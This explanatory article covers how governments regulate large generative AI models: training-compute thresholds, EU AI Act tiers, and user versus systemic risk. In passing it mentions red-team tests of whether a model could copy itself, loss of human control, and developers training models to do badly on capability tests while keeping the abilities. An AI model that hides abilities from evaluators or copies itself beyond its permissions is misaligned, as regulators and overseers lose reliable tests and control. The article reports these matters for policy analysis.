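# User risks and systemic risks from generative AI, and the global debate over regulating the largest models

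## Foundation models, training compute and how a legal threshold works

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a request. It became a mass product after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. By February 2026, about 900 million people were using ChatGPT every week. The technology can harm its users, for instance by giving them bad medical advice. It can also harm society as a whole, for instance by helping someone attack a power grid or spread large numbers of forgeries during an election. Governments disagree about what should make a company subject to special rules. Some look at the amount of computation used to train a model, some at what the model can do, and others at the size of the company or how people use the product. Much of that disagreement stems from how companies build these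 systems.

### One model, many products

Nearly every generative AI product is built on a foundation model, meaning a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. A language model of this kind is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, the developer's computers feed the model text in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of one, compare its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so the developer can use trillions of tokens. People can use the same finished model to draft a contract, debug a program or get emotional support.

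Leading models are expensive to train but cheap to adapt, so a few companies train them and many others adapt them. Even Apple runs the new version of its voice assistant, Siri, on a custom model from Google's Gemini family, as Stan (2026) reported in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*. Other companies fine-tune existing models, meaning they train them further on their own specialised data. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of two firms that fine-tune OpenAI's models on proprietary legal data. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) puts the number of such developers in the thousands. By then, Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified copies of earlier ones.

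Suppose a company builds a research assistant for lawyers on an OpenAI model and sells it to a law firm. OpenAI is the developer, the company that built the assistant and the firm that uses it are both deployers, and the lawyer who types in a question is the user. The client whose case depends on the answer has none of these roles. One company can also be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it trains the model behind ChatGPT and runs the product. EU law assigns the roles a little differently. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, OpenAI would be the "provider" of a model, the company that built the assistant would be the provider of an "AI system", and only the law firm would be a deployer. A person using a chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer.

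This structure gives lawmakers reasons to regulate both developers and deployers. Adapted models inherit the defects of the foundation model beneath them, as *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warned, and *AI Supply Chains* (2025) notes that a flaw in a single update to OpenAI's GPT could spread to many downstream products. That favours rules for the developer, who can fix the defect once for all of them. But deployers customise the model for the settings where harm occurs, and they are often smaller and less technically able than the developer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single party controls the whole chain, so a law that puts the entire burden on one party makes it responsible for things it can neither see nor change. A developer may not know, for example, that a clinic is using its model to decide which patients to see first.

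### Counting the arithmetic of training

A rule that applies only to "large" models needs a measure of size. Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps that go into training a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as digits and an exponent, much as scientists write 6.02 × 10^23. The laws count total operations, however long the training takes, rather than the operations per second that chip makers advertise.

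For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working backward through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about twice as many operations, or four. The formula fits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, using the full parameter count would overestimate the compute.

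Take a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and below 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's frontier AI law, SB 53. The developer could exceed the higher threshold without adding parameters by training the model on about 42 trillion tokens.

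A smaller model can therefore take more compute to train than a larger one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include two examples. One language model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, using 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, and only the smaller model exceeds it.

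A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved in practice. One model in the guidelines took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At half of their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, that makes about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, training the 400-billion-parameter model would take 10,000 such chips roughly twelve weeks.

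Neither method determines which computation to count. The European Commission wants developers to include fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even data they discard. They may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose abilities they distil into a smaller one. Leaving out the parent model makes a large difference if it was enormous. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent. A model estimated at 3.6 × 10^25 is above the EU's threshold even with that margin of error, but one estimated at 9 × 10^24 could be on either side.

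The formula also helps to decide when a company that modifies a model has in effect made a new one. The Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A company that fine-tunes the 400-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens adds less than 0.1% to that compute. It would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach a third. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify for now, so nearly all companies that build on other people's models do not have the duties of a model provider, though rules for their own products may still apply to them.

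### Trigger, duty and harm

Arguments about thresholds often conflate three things: the trigger, which is the fact that brings someone under a rule; the duty, which is what the rule then requires them to do; and the harm, which is what the rule is supposed to prevent. The first prominent compute threshold in the United States, in the executive order President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, shows how the three differ (Executive Order 14110, Federal Register, 2023).

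The order required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, an interim threshold that the Commerce Department could later change. They had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. These included tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, presumably because such a model might be dangerous at a much smaller size.

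The order separately required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and computing power. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days, so the government could learn who was able to train a very large model before anyone had done so. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

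People who say that compute is a poor sign of danger are objecting to the trigger, and replying that the duty was only paperwork does not answer them. Those who say that filing reports never stopped an attack are objecting to the duty, and a better trigger would not satisfy them. Sceptics who doubt that language models help anyone build a biological weapon are disputing the harm. The parts still affect one another. A crude trigger is tolerable when the duty is light, because the developer of a harmless model caught by mistake only has to fill in a few forms. If the duty were to obtain a licence, the same mistake could keep a useful product off the market.

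Trump's own order of June 2026 changed both which models are covered and what is required of their developers. The Congressional Research Service explained in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order selects models by classified tests of their hacking ability and leaves participation in the government's review voluntary.

### Four kinds of threshold

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have used a training cost of $100 million as its threshold. He then asked three scholars to help the state work out an approach to generative AI. The resulting report, published in June 2025, took no side on any particular bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value of some quantity receives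 more scrutiny. Under American banking law, for example, a bank with $250 billion in assets counts as systemically important and one with slightly less does not, although the two pose nearly the same risk. For AI, the report identifies four kinds of quantity that a threshold could use.

| Kind of threshold | Possible measure | What a regulator needs to know | When the answer is available |
|---|---|---|---|
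| Developer | Revenue, number of employees | The company's accounts or payroll | Before training |
| Cost of training | FLOP, dollars | How much computing the developer plans to use and does use | As an estimate before training |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Results of trustworthy tests | After training |
| Impact | Number of business users, use in hiring or health care | Who relies on the model and for what, including through other companies' products | After release |

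The last column matters because lawmakers who want to act early have to rely on measures that are available early, and these are only indirect indicators of harm. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model can estimate before training that it will use 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but it cannot test what the model does until the model exists. The number of hospitals that depend on the model will become known only after release, and perhaps never if anyone can download the parameters. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a law can hardly require a company to handle training data carefully if the company learns only after deployment that the law covers it.

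A regulator also has to be able to check whether a model meets the threshold. An outside laboratory with access to the model can repeat a capability test, but checking a compute figure requires someone who can monitor the data centres, such as the cloud company that runs them. If companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many may decide that it does not, a lesson the report draws from an earlier AI rule in New York.

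Bommasani and colleagues are most critical of general measures of company size. A headcount rule could miss DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built a highly influential model, yet catch an old industrial giant that is only experimenting with AI. They think better of compute, because developers know it early and there are fairly settled methods for counting it, but only as an easy first filter. Compute doesn't reflect how a model spreads through the economy, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability. They find tests of dangerous capabilities and measures of real-world impact more promising, but there is no agreement on which tests to trust, and developers often lack data on how their models are used. SB 53, which California enacted later in 2025, combined two of the four kinds of threshold. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that cross the compute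 line and also have revenue above $500 million (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

The report's default advice is to pick the measure that fits the law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups can exempt companies by headcount or revenue. A law meant to stop criminals from misusing a model should be based on what the model can do, and one concerned with large-scale disruption should be based on how widely people rely on the model. To follow this advice, lawmakers must first say which harm they have in mind.

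## What separates a risk to users from a systemic risk

User risk is the chance that a person comes to harm through their own use of a model. A clear example is a man who asks a chatbot whether he can take two medicines together, gets a wrong answer and ends up in hospital. The victim is identifiable, and the interaction can be traced because the conversation is probably still in his account. He can also seek a remedy, for instance by suing the company that runs the chatbot, though he may lose.

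If a student uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, she suffers a third-party harm, meaning harm to an identifiable person who is not the user. She may be able to sue the student or go to the police, but she never used the model, and the record of how he made the picture is in his account. A client whose lawyer relies on a faulty AI research assistant is in the same position.

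These marks don't depend on how severe the harm is. In the definitions section of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a "serious incident" can be the death of one person or the serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The death is as grave as harm gets for that person, but it is still an individual harm. The number of victims alone doesn't make a harm systemic either. If the same wrong answer about medicines puts 10,000 people in hospital, each of them can still show the conversation that harmed them and bring a claim.

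### Harms that add up and harms to something shared

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) gives the clearest account of harms that go beyond those to individuals. Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, defines harm as the wrongful setback of an interest and distinguishes three kinds by whose interest is set back. Her main example is a facial recognition system that works badly on people of colour. A man whom the police stop because of a false match suffers individual harm. All the people whom the system treats this way suffer collective harm, which is the sum of their individual harms. But everyone, including people who have never been scanned, also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and Smuha calls damage to that interest societal harm. Similarly, if judges rely on software that nobody in the courtroom can explain, the damage to the courts'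 integrity also affects people who never go to court.

The distinction matters because European law mostly relies on individuals to challenge harmful uses of AI, and Smuha identifies three reasons why they often won't. They may not know that an AI system harmed them, or be able to prove it (the knowledge gap problem). The harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit (the threshold problem). Or a person may have agreed to the practice in return for something they wanted, which doesn't help the other people it affects (the egocentrism problem). Societal harm also tends to appear late and to build up from many small acts by many organisations, so no single organisation looks responsible.

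Smuha proposes remedies for AI similar to those in EU environmental law. A factory's neighbours may each lose too little to sue, and some of the people breathing its pollution may live in another country. EU law therefore requires big projects to be assessed before they go ahead, funds an agency to monitor the environment, and lets members of the public obtain information and challenge certain decisions without proving that they were personally harmed.

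When a harm is spread thinly enough, nobody has a case worth bringing. That legal problem remains even if, as a sceptic could argue, society has no interests apart from those of its members and "societal harm" is just individual harm spread very thin. The argument is weaker in another respect, because all three obstacles can also block claims for purely individual harm. Someone who receives slightly worse financial advice from a chatbot may never find out, and may have lost only fifty euros. That could be a good reason for a regulator to step in, but it does not make the harm societal. A better test is whether people who never used the system, and whom nobody could identify as its victims, have also lost something.

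### Four meanings of "systemic risk"

Laws and expert reports rarely speak of "societal harm". They speak of systemic risk, and they mean at least four different things by it.

The term "systemic risk" has its longest history in finance. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) quotes Kaufman and Scott, who defined it as the risk of a breakdown in a whole system rather than in its parts, with correlated movements among most of the parts as the evidence. For example, one bank fails, its lenders don't get their money back, and some of them fail too. The European Union's regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches over the financial system, defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in that system that could seriously damage the real economy and the EU's internal market. This definition excludes harm that doesn't spread beyond the person who suffers it.

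Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) uses the same words for something much wider. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from how their services work or how people use them. The law does not define the term. It lists four areas instead, which Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, sets out:

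- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing.

Some of these are shared goods, and others belong to individuals, such as the fundamental rights to privacy and a high level of consumer protection. Griffin compares the list to Borges's nonsensical taxonomy of animals and cites another scholar's summary that platforms must protect "everything we cherish". Under this law, then, a risk becomes systemic largely because a very large service is involved. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that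 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function. OpenAI must now assess the function's effects, including those on users' mental wellbeing.

This breadth partly answers a criticism in *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis for Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium). In it, the trade policy adviser Heidi Lund argues that EU rules mainly respond to illegality or clear individual harm, and miss the slow, cumulative effects of lawful choices about what to rank, recommend or nudge people towards. But Article 34 covers effects on civic discourse even when no one has broken the law. Lund asks for better data and firmer enforcement of existing laws, and proposes no new ones.

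Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Read literally, this means that an unchanged model can lose them because its competitors improve, even if people can still do the same damage with it. Karathanasis, in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, adds that using both "high-impact" and "significant impact" invites confusion about where the risk comes from and how far its effects must extend.

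The fourth meaning comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In its second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "systemic" for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, and note that the EU uses the word differently. They sort risks into three groups:

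- malicious use, which covers criminal content such as scams and fake intimate images, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons;
- malfunctions, which cover unreliable output and loss of human control over AI;
- systemic risks, which cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

The first edition, published in January 2025, also listed market concentration as a systemic risk. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope and no section on market concentration.

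Applying the four meanings to the same cases shows how far apart they are.

| Risk | Finance | Digital Services Act | AI Act | International AI Safety Report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | No | Possibly, if the help comes through a very large service | Yes, if it takes the most advanced capabilities | No, malicious use |
| Demand for junior writers falls | No | Not one of the listed areas | Doubtful, since older models can write too | Yes |
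| Users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot | No | Yes, if it is part of a very large service and the harm is serious | Doubtful, for the same reason | Yes |
| Many banks rely on one model and it fails | Yes | No | Only if the failure is specific to the most advanced capabilities | Unclear, since faulty output is a malfunction |

The row on biological weapons is the most awkward. They are close to the standard example of a systemic risk in debates over the AI Act, and the EU's code of practice for the largest models lists them as one, but the report by Bengio and colleagues puts them in a different group. Neither classification is a mistake, because the EU classifies risks by which models they come from and the report classifies them by how the harm comes about. But anyone who cites the report's evidence on "systemic risks" to defend the AI Act's duties for large models will be citing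 evidence about hiring and critical thinking.

*Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023), written for a German think tank while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, had already sorted nine risks in a similar way to the report. The risks from unreliability are discrimination, misinformation and privacy violations, and accidents. The risks from misuse are cyber crime, biosecurity threats and politically motivated misuse. The systemic risks arise from the concentration of AI development in a few companies and the rapid adoption of their systems. They are the centralisation of economic power, the spread of a few developers' values to a vast number of users, and disruption where society cannot adapt in time. As an early sign of this spread of values, the paper cites a study in which ChatGPT's answers to a German voting-advice questionnaire repeatedly came out closest to the Green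 party. A political leaning in one chatbot matters little by itself, but if hundreds of millions of people consult the same few chatbots, the range of views in circulation could narrow.

Both schemes sort risks by cause, which helps in finding the right fix. A developer can train a model to be more accurate, but that does nothing to stop a criminal from misusing it. The schemes are of little help, though, in telling user risks from systemic ones. Maham and Küspert's unreliability group ranges from one user receiving a false statement to accidents that might threaten human survival, and the "malfunctions" of the 2026 report cover almost the same range.

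### What correlation does to compensation

The financial meaning is very useful because it allows calculation. Suppose a service has N users, each with a probability p of suffering a particular harm in a given year, and the correlation between any two users' outcomes is r. If r is 0, knowing that one user was harmed doesn't help predict whether another will be. If r is 1, either every user is harmed or none is.

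The expected number of victims is Np, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, is another matter. Each user contributes p(1 − p) to it. Each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of users contributes a further r × p(1 − p). Together that makes:

Variance = Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

If each of a million users has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmed in a given year, the average is 1,000 victims a year. If the harms are independent, the standard deviation is about 32, so nearly every year brings between 900 and 1,100 victims. If the correlation r between any two users' harms is only 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 3,160, because that small correlation applies to roughly a trillion ordered pairs of users.

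A standard deviation three times the average is hard to picture, since the number of victims can't fall below zero. It can arise if nothing goes wrong in ten years out of eleven, on average, and in the other year a bad update goes out to everyone and harms 1.1 percent of users, or about 11,000 people. The long-run average is still 1,000 a year.

A fund that pays each victim €10,000 and collects €10 a year from each user would take in €10 million a year. When the harms are independent, claims will be close to €10 million every year, and a modest reserve covers the difference. When they follow the bad-update pattern, the fund needs €110 million all at once. It will have collected enough only if the first bad year comes in the eleventh year or later, and there is a 61 percent chance that it comes sooner. A company that pays damages from its own funds has the same problem, and if it goes bankrupt,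 the victims' valid legal claims are worth little. Some of what victims need may also be impossible to buy quickly. A health service can treat 1,000 extra patients over a year more easily than 11,000 in a week.

Adding users does little to make total harm more predictable when failures are correlated. Insurance normally works better with more customers because independent misfortunes average out. With ten million users and no correlation, the standard deviation falls from about 3 percent of the average to 1 percent. With a correlation of 0.01, it stays at more than three times the average however many users join. This is a reason to prevent correlated failures in advance, or at least to require reserves, whereas paying people afterwards may be enough for independent harms. The 0.01 is only an illustration, and how closely the errors of real AI models are correlated has to be measured.

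The calculation counts victims, so it omits harms that have no individual victims to count. The 11,000 people in the bad year are all users with names and claims, and their case is systemic because they are harmed together. The formula cannot represent a loss of public trust in the courts, because no value of N would make sense. Correlated harm and harm to something shared are separate reasons for calling a risk systemic, and a risk may involve either one without the other.

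### Dependence and manipulation

Emotional dependence on chatbots is hard to classify because it harms individual users in private but affects many of them. Bengio and colleagues report an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment, which was roughly a million people when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. The 2026 report treats such dependence as a systemic risk in its chapter on autonomy. Maham and Küspert likewise listed mental health concerns among the disruptions of adopting AI too fast.

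Harm from companion chatbots is mostly a user risk by the criteria at the start of this section. There are actual victims and conversations to examine, although it would be hard to prove that the chatbot caused the harm, since people who are already vulnerable tend to use chatbots more heavily. The obstacles Smuha describes all apply. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day may not think that anything is wrong, and he chose to do it. A million cases like his would be a serious collective harm, and a government could reasonably regulate companion chatbots for that reason without calling the risk systemic.

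Dependence on chatbots could become a systemic risk in two ways. First, so many people could withdraw into conversations with chatbots that people who don't use them would also have fewer friends and neighbours around. There is no good evidence of this so far, and studies disagree even about whether chatbots make their own users lonelier. Second, everyone who depends on the same chatbot depends on the same company, which can change the chatbot's personality or shut it down in an afternoon. Its dependent users would then be distressed at the same time, as in the bad-update year, even if they had become dependent one by one.

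Manipulation also works on one person at a time, and whether it is a user risk or a systemic risk depends on what the manipulator wants. If a chatbot talks people into overpriced insurance, each customer loses money, and the total harm is the sum of their losses. If it talks people into changing their vote, each of them loses little, and most will never notice. But if 5,000 out of a million voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin moves by 10,000 votes, which is enough to decide a close election for everybody, including those who never used the chatbot. Smuha uses voter manipulation to show that a person who agrees to let a company use his data can't agree on behalf of the rest of the electorate.

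Whether a risk is systemic also depends on whether the effects on individual users push in the same direction. Suppose a chatbot changes the votes of 10,000 people. If each is as likely to move one way as the other, most of the changes cancel out, and the margin typically shifts by around 200 votes. If all 10,000 move the same way, the margin shifts by 20,000. Each conversation could be equally manipulative in both cases, so an investigator who read them one by one for harm to users would miss what makes the second case a threat to the election.

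The 2026 report oddly puts emotional dependence under systemic risks and manipulation under malicious use, because it sorts risks by cause and manipulation, unlike dependence, usually has a culprit. Under the EU's platform law, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) treat effects on electoral processes as systemic risks that the largest services must reduce, whether or not any individual voter has a complaint.

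### Is a vague definition a defect?

Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, thinks the AI Act's version of systemic risk has made matters worse. He argues that lawmakers did not know what harm the largest models might do, so they wrote their uncertainty permanently into the law. He calls this the institutionalisation of uncertainty.

The tests for systemic risk do not describe any risk. One compares a model with the best existing models and the other measures training compute, so both are based on models that already exist. A developer who learns that its model meets either test still doesn't know which harms it is meant to prevent under the law. Scientific understanding may also change after a rule is in place. Carey borrows an example from fisheries, where the EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, and experts later questioned whether catching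 the big ones was any better for the stock.

Carey's second complaint is about who fills the gap. The details went into a voluntary code of practice, which developers helped to draft along with academics and civil society groups. He suspects that this favours risks that engineers can measure. In the third draft, risks to fundamental rights had moved from the list that developers must consider to a list that they might consider.

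Carey's third complaint is that the Act assigns systemic risk to models, while the harm occurs through the products built on them. A company that builds a product on a model with systemic risk may face only some transparency duties, unless the product falls into one of the Act's separate high-risk categories. He admits that the obvious fix, giving those companies heavier duties, could overwhelm small firms.

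Carey still considers regulation essential, and his account contains a good argument for flexible wording. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, with rules organised around particular uses of AI systems. ChatGPT, which has no single intended use, then appeared during the negotiations and nearly derailed them. A closed list of systemic risks from 2021 would probably have been out of date before the Act became law. Griffin argues that the ambiguity of "risk" in the Digital Services Act is part of what makes the word useful, because regulators, companies and researchers with different aims can all work with it. She also notes that a government could abuse more prescriptive rules for online media to suppress speech.

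But Griffin's main conclusion is close to Carey's. When a term is open to interpretation, whoever has the most staff and the best data gets to decide what it means, and that will usually be the regulated company. Political disagreements, such as those over what good civic discourse is, then become technical questions for its compliance department, even though a risk assessment will not settle them.

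A vague definition, like a crude trigger, does less harm when the duty is light. If a company only has to look for systemic risks and publish what it finds, an open definition may even lead it to find dangers that legislators did not think of. A vague definition is much harder to defend when a penalty depends on it. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and a company facing such a fine is entitled to know beforehand what it has to prevent.

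## The case for regulating the models trained with the most compute

A developer can work out with a few multiplications whether the AI Act's strictest rules for models apply, even though it may not know which harms the Act expects it to prevent. This practicality is a large part of the case for compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler (2024), who both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, set out that case in detail in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They call training compute the most suitable measure currently available for deciding which models deserve a regulator's attention.

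### A first filter

Supporters' argument starts from experimental findings known as scaling laws. When developers train a model with more compute, its errors in predicting text outside its training data shrink in a regular way. Models that predict better usually do better at practical tasks too. A more capable model is more dangerous when a criminal uses it, and more people will rely on it, so its failures can do more harm.

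Heim and Koessler concede that other measures, such as tests of what a model can do, track danger more closely. But compute is easier to use, because developers know roughly how much a model will need before they start training it. A government can therefore require them to protect the model's parameters from theft during training. Compute is also hard to game. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the ability the test was meant to detect, but a developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model.

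Cloud companies can also check how much compute a training run used without seeing the developer's code or data. This is probably the weakest of the practical arguments, because some developers run their own data centres, and an inspector can check a declared training run more easily than find a hidden one. The European Commission Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses the difficulties of both tasks.

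Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small developers such as university groups. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP training run and $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run, assuming optimistic 2024 prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

Compute does not measure risk, as Heim and Koessler say repeatedly. It correlates loosely with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. If each correlation had a magnitude of 0.8 and each quantity depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. The 0.8 is invented to illustrate how a chain of fairly good indicators can produce a mediocre one.

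They therefore want the threshold to decide only which developers the regulator examines. A developer above the line would have to report its model, test it and assess the risks, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. It could drop any precautions that proved unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment. They think most rules on AI should not depend on compute at all. For example, rules against biased hiring should apply to any hiring software, and copyright rules should apply to every general-purpose model.

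If the duties are light, it is tolerable for a compute threshold to cover a harmless model, but light duties don't help when the threshold misses a small, dangerous one. A law based on compute therefore needs another way to cover models below the threshold.

### How a model reaches the EU's upper tier

The AI Act has two tiers of rules for models, and the lower tier covers all general-purpose models. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, the European Commission looks at whether it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP of compute and whether it can generate text or speech, or images or video from a written prompt. A model that meets both criteria but can only transcribe speech is not covered, however much compute was used to train it. The Stack reported that, around the time the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201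 models above the compute threshold, and possibly another 126.

Under Articles 53 and 54, developers in this tier must document how they built and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers that release a model free of charge under an open-source licence are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements unless the model reaches the upper tier.

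The upper tier of the EU AI Act is for models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The law therefore treats training compute as evidence of capability, and a developer can dispute the presumption. This is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend.

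A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the main training run starts. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would report 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and explain how it calculated that figure about twelve weeks before finishing the model.

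When a developer notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model does not belong in the upper tier. It has to provide evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and the Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. The notification may be due before training begins, when the developer has only forecasts of the model's capability, which Heim and Koessler consider highly unreliable. A developer cannot avoid the upper tier by promising good safeguards, because the Commission's view is that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

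The developer has to comply while it waits for the Commission's decision. If the Commission rejects its arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when the developer hears of the decision, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

Below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission can place a model in the upper tier by designating it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must decide whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists what it has to consider, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the list:

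- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as biological sequences;
- its results in tests of capability, its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to have a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model;
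- the number of registered end users, for which the Annex sets no figure.

A model with 12,000 business users is therefore not automatically in the upper tier, because the presumption settles only one item on the list and the Commission still has to weigh the others. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it gives new reasons.

Designation can in principle cover a small but dangerous model, but somebody has to identify the model first, because developers currently have to notify the Commission only when a model meets a compute threshold. A company that trains a worrying model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP has no duty to report it.

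Article 55 sets out the extra duties for the upper tier. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must test their models with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the machines they run on against theft and misuse. The duty to reduce risks seems to be more than a filter should trigger, but Heim and Koessler think it can still fit their scheme if the detailed rules make the required safeguards depend on test results.

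### Which compute counts, and for whom

Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. They see no empirical basis for adding the later stages, because the scaling laws describe pre-training. When they wrote, the later stages usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14 percent, leaving aside one small robotics model. Yet those stages, together with other improvements made after pre-training, could improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times more compute would.

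The European Commission follows the Act and counts nearly all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training and 2 × 10^24 in later stages is above the EU's threshold, but would be below it if only pre-training counted. A developer that merges several models into one must include the compute used to train each of them. Developers can leave out the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data and to train separate models that only score the main model's answers.

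The Commission's approach seems safer. If only pre-training counted, a developer close to the threshold could stay under it by moving work into later stages. Heim and Koessler raise the practical worry that every company fine-tuning a model would have to recalculate its compute. This matters less under the EU's rule that a company modifying a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

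Developers often keep their compute figures secret, which leaves their customers less freedom to adapt the models under that rule. A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original figure must instead use a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for an upper-tier model. A company fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model would reach that limit after about 1.4 trillion tokens, whereas a company that knew the true figure could use 5 trillion.

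A company that becomes a provider by heavily modifying an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model was in the upper tier, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties for the new version. The Commission's reason is that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risks.

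A company can also become a provider without changing a model. If the original developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU and another company puts the model into a product there, the second company is responsible for the model.

### The Code of Practice

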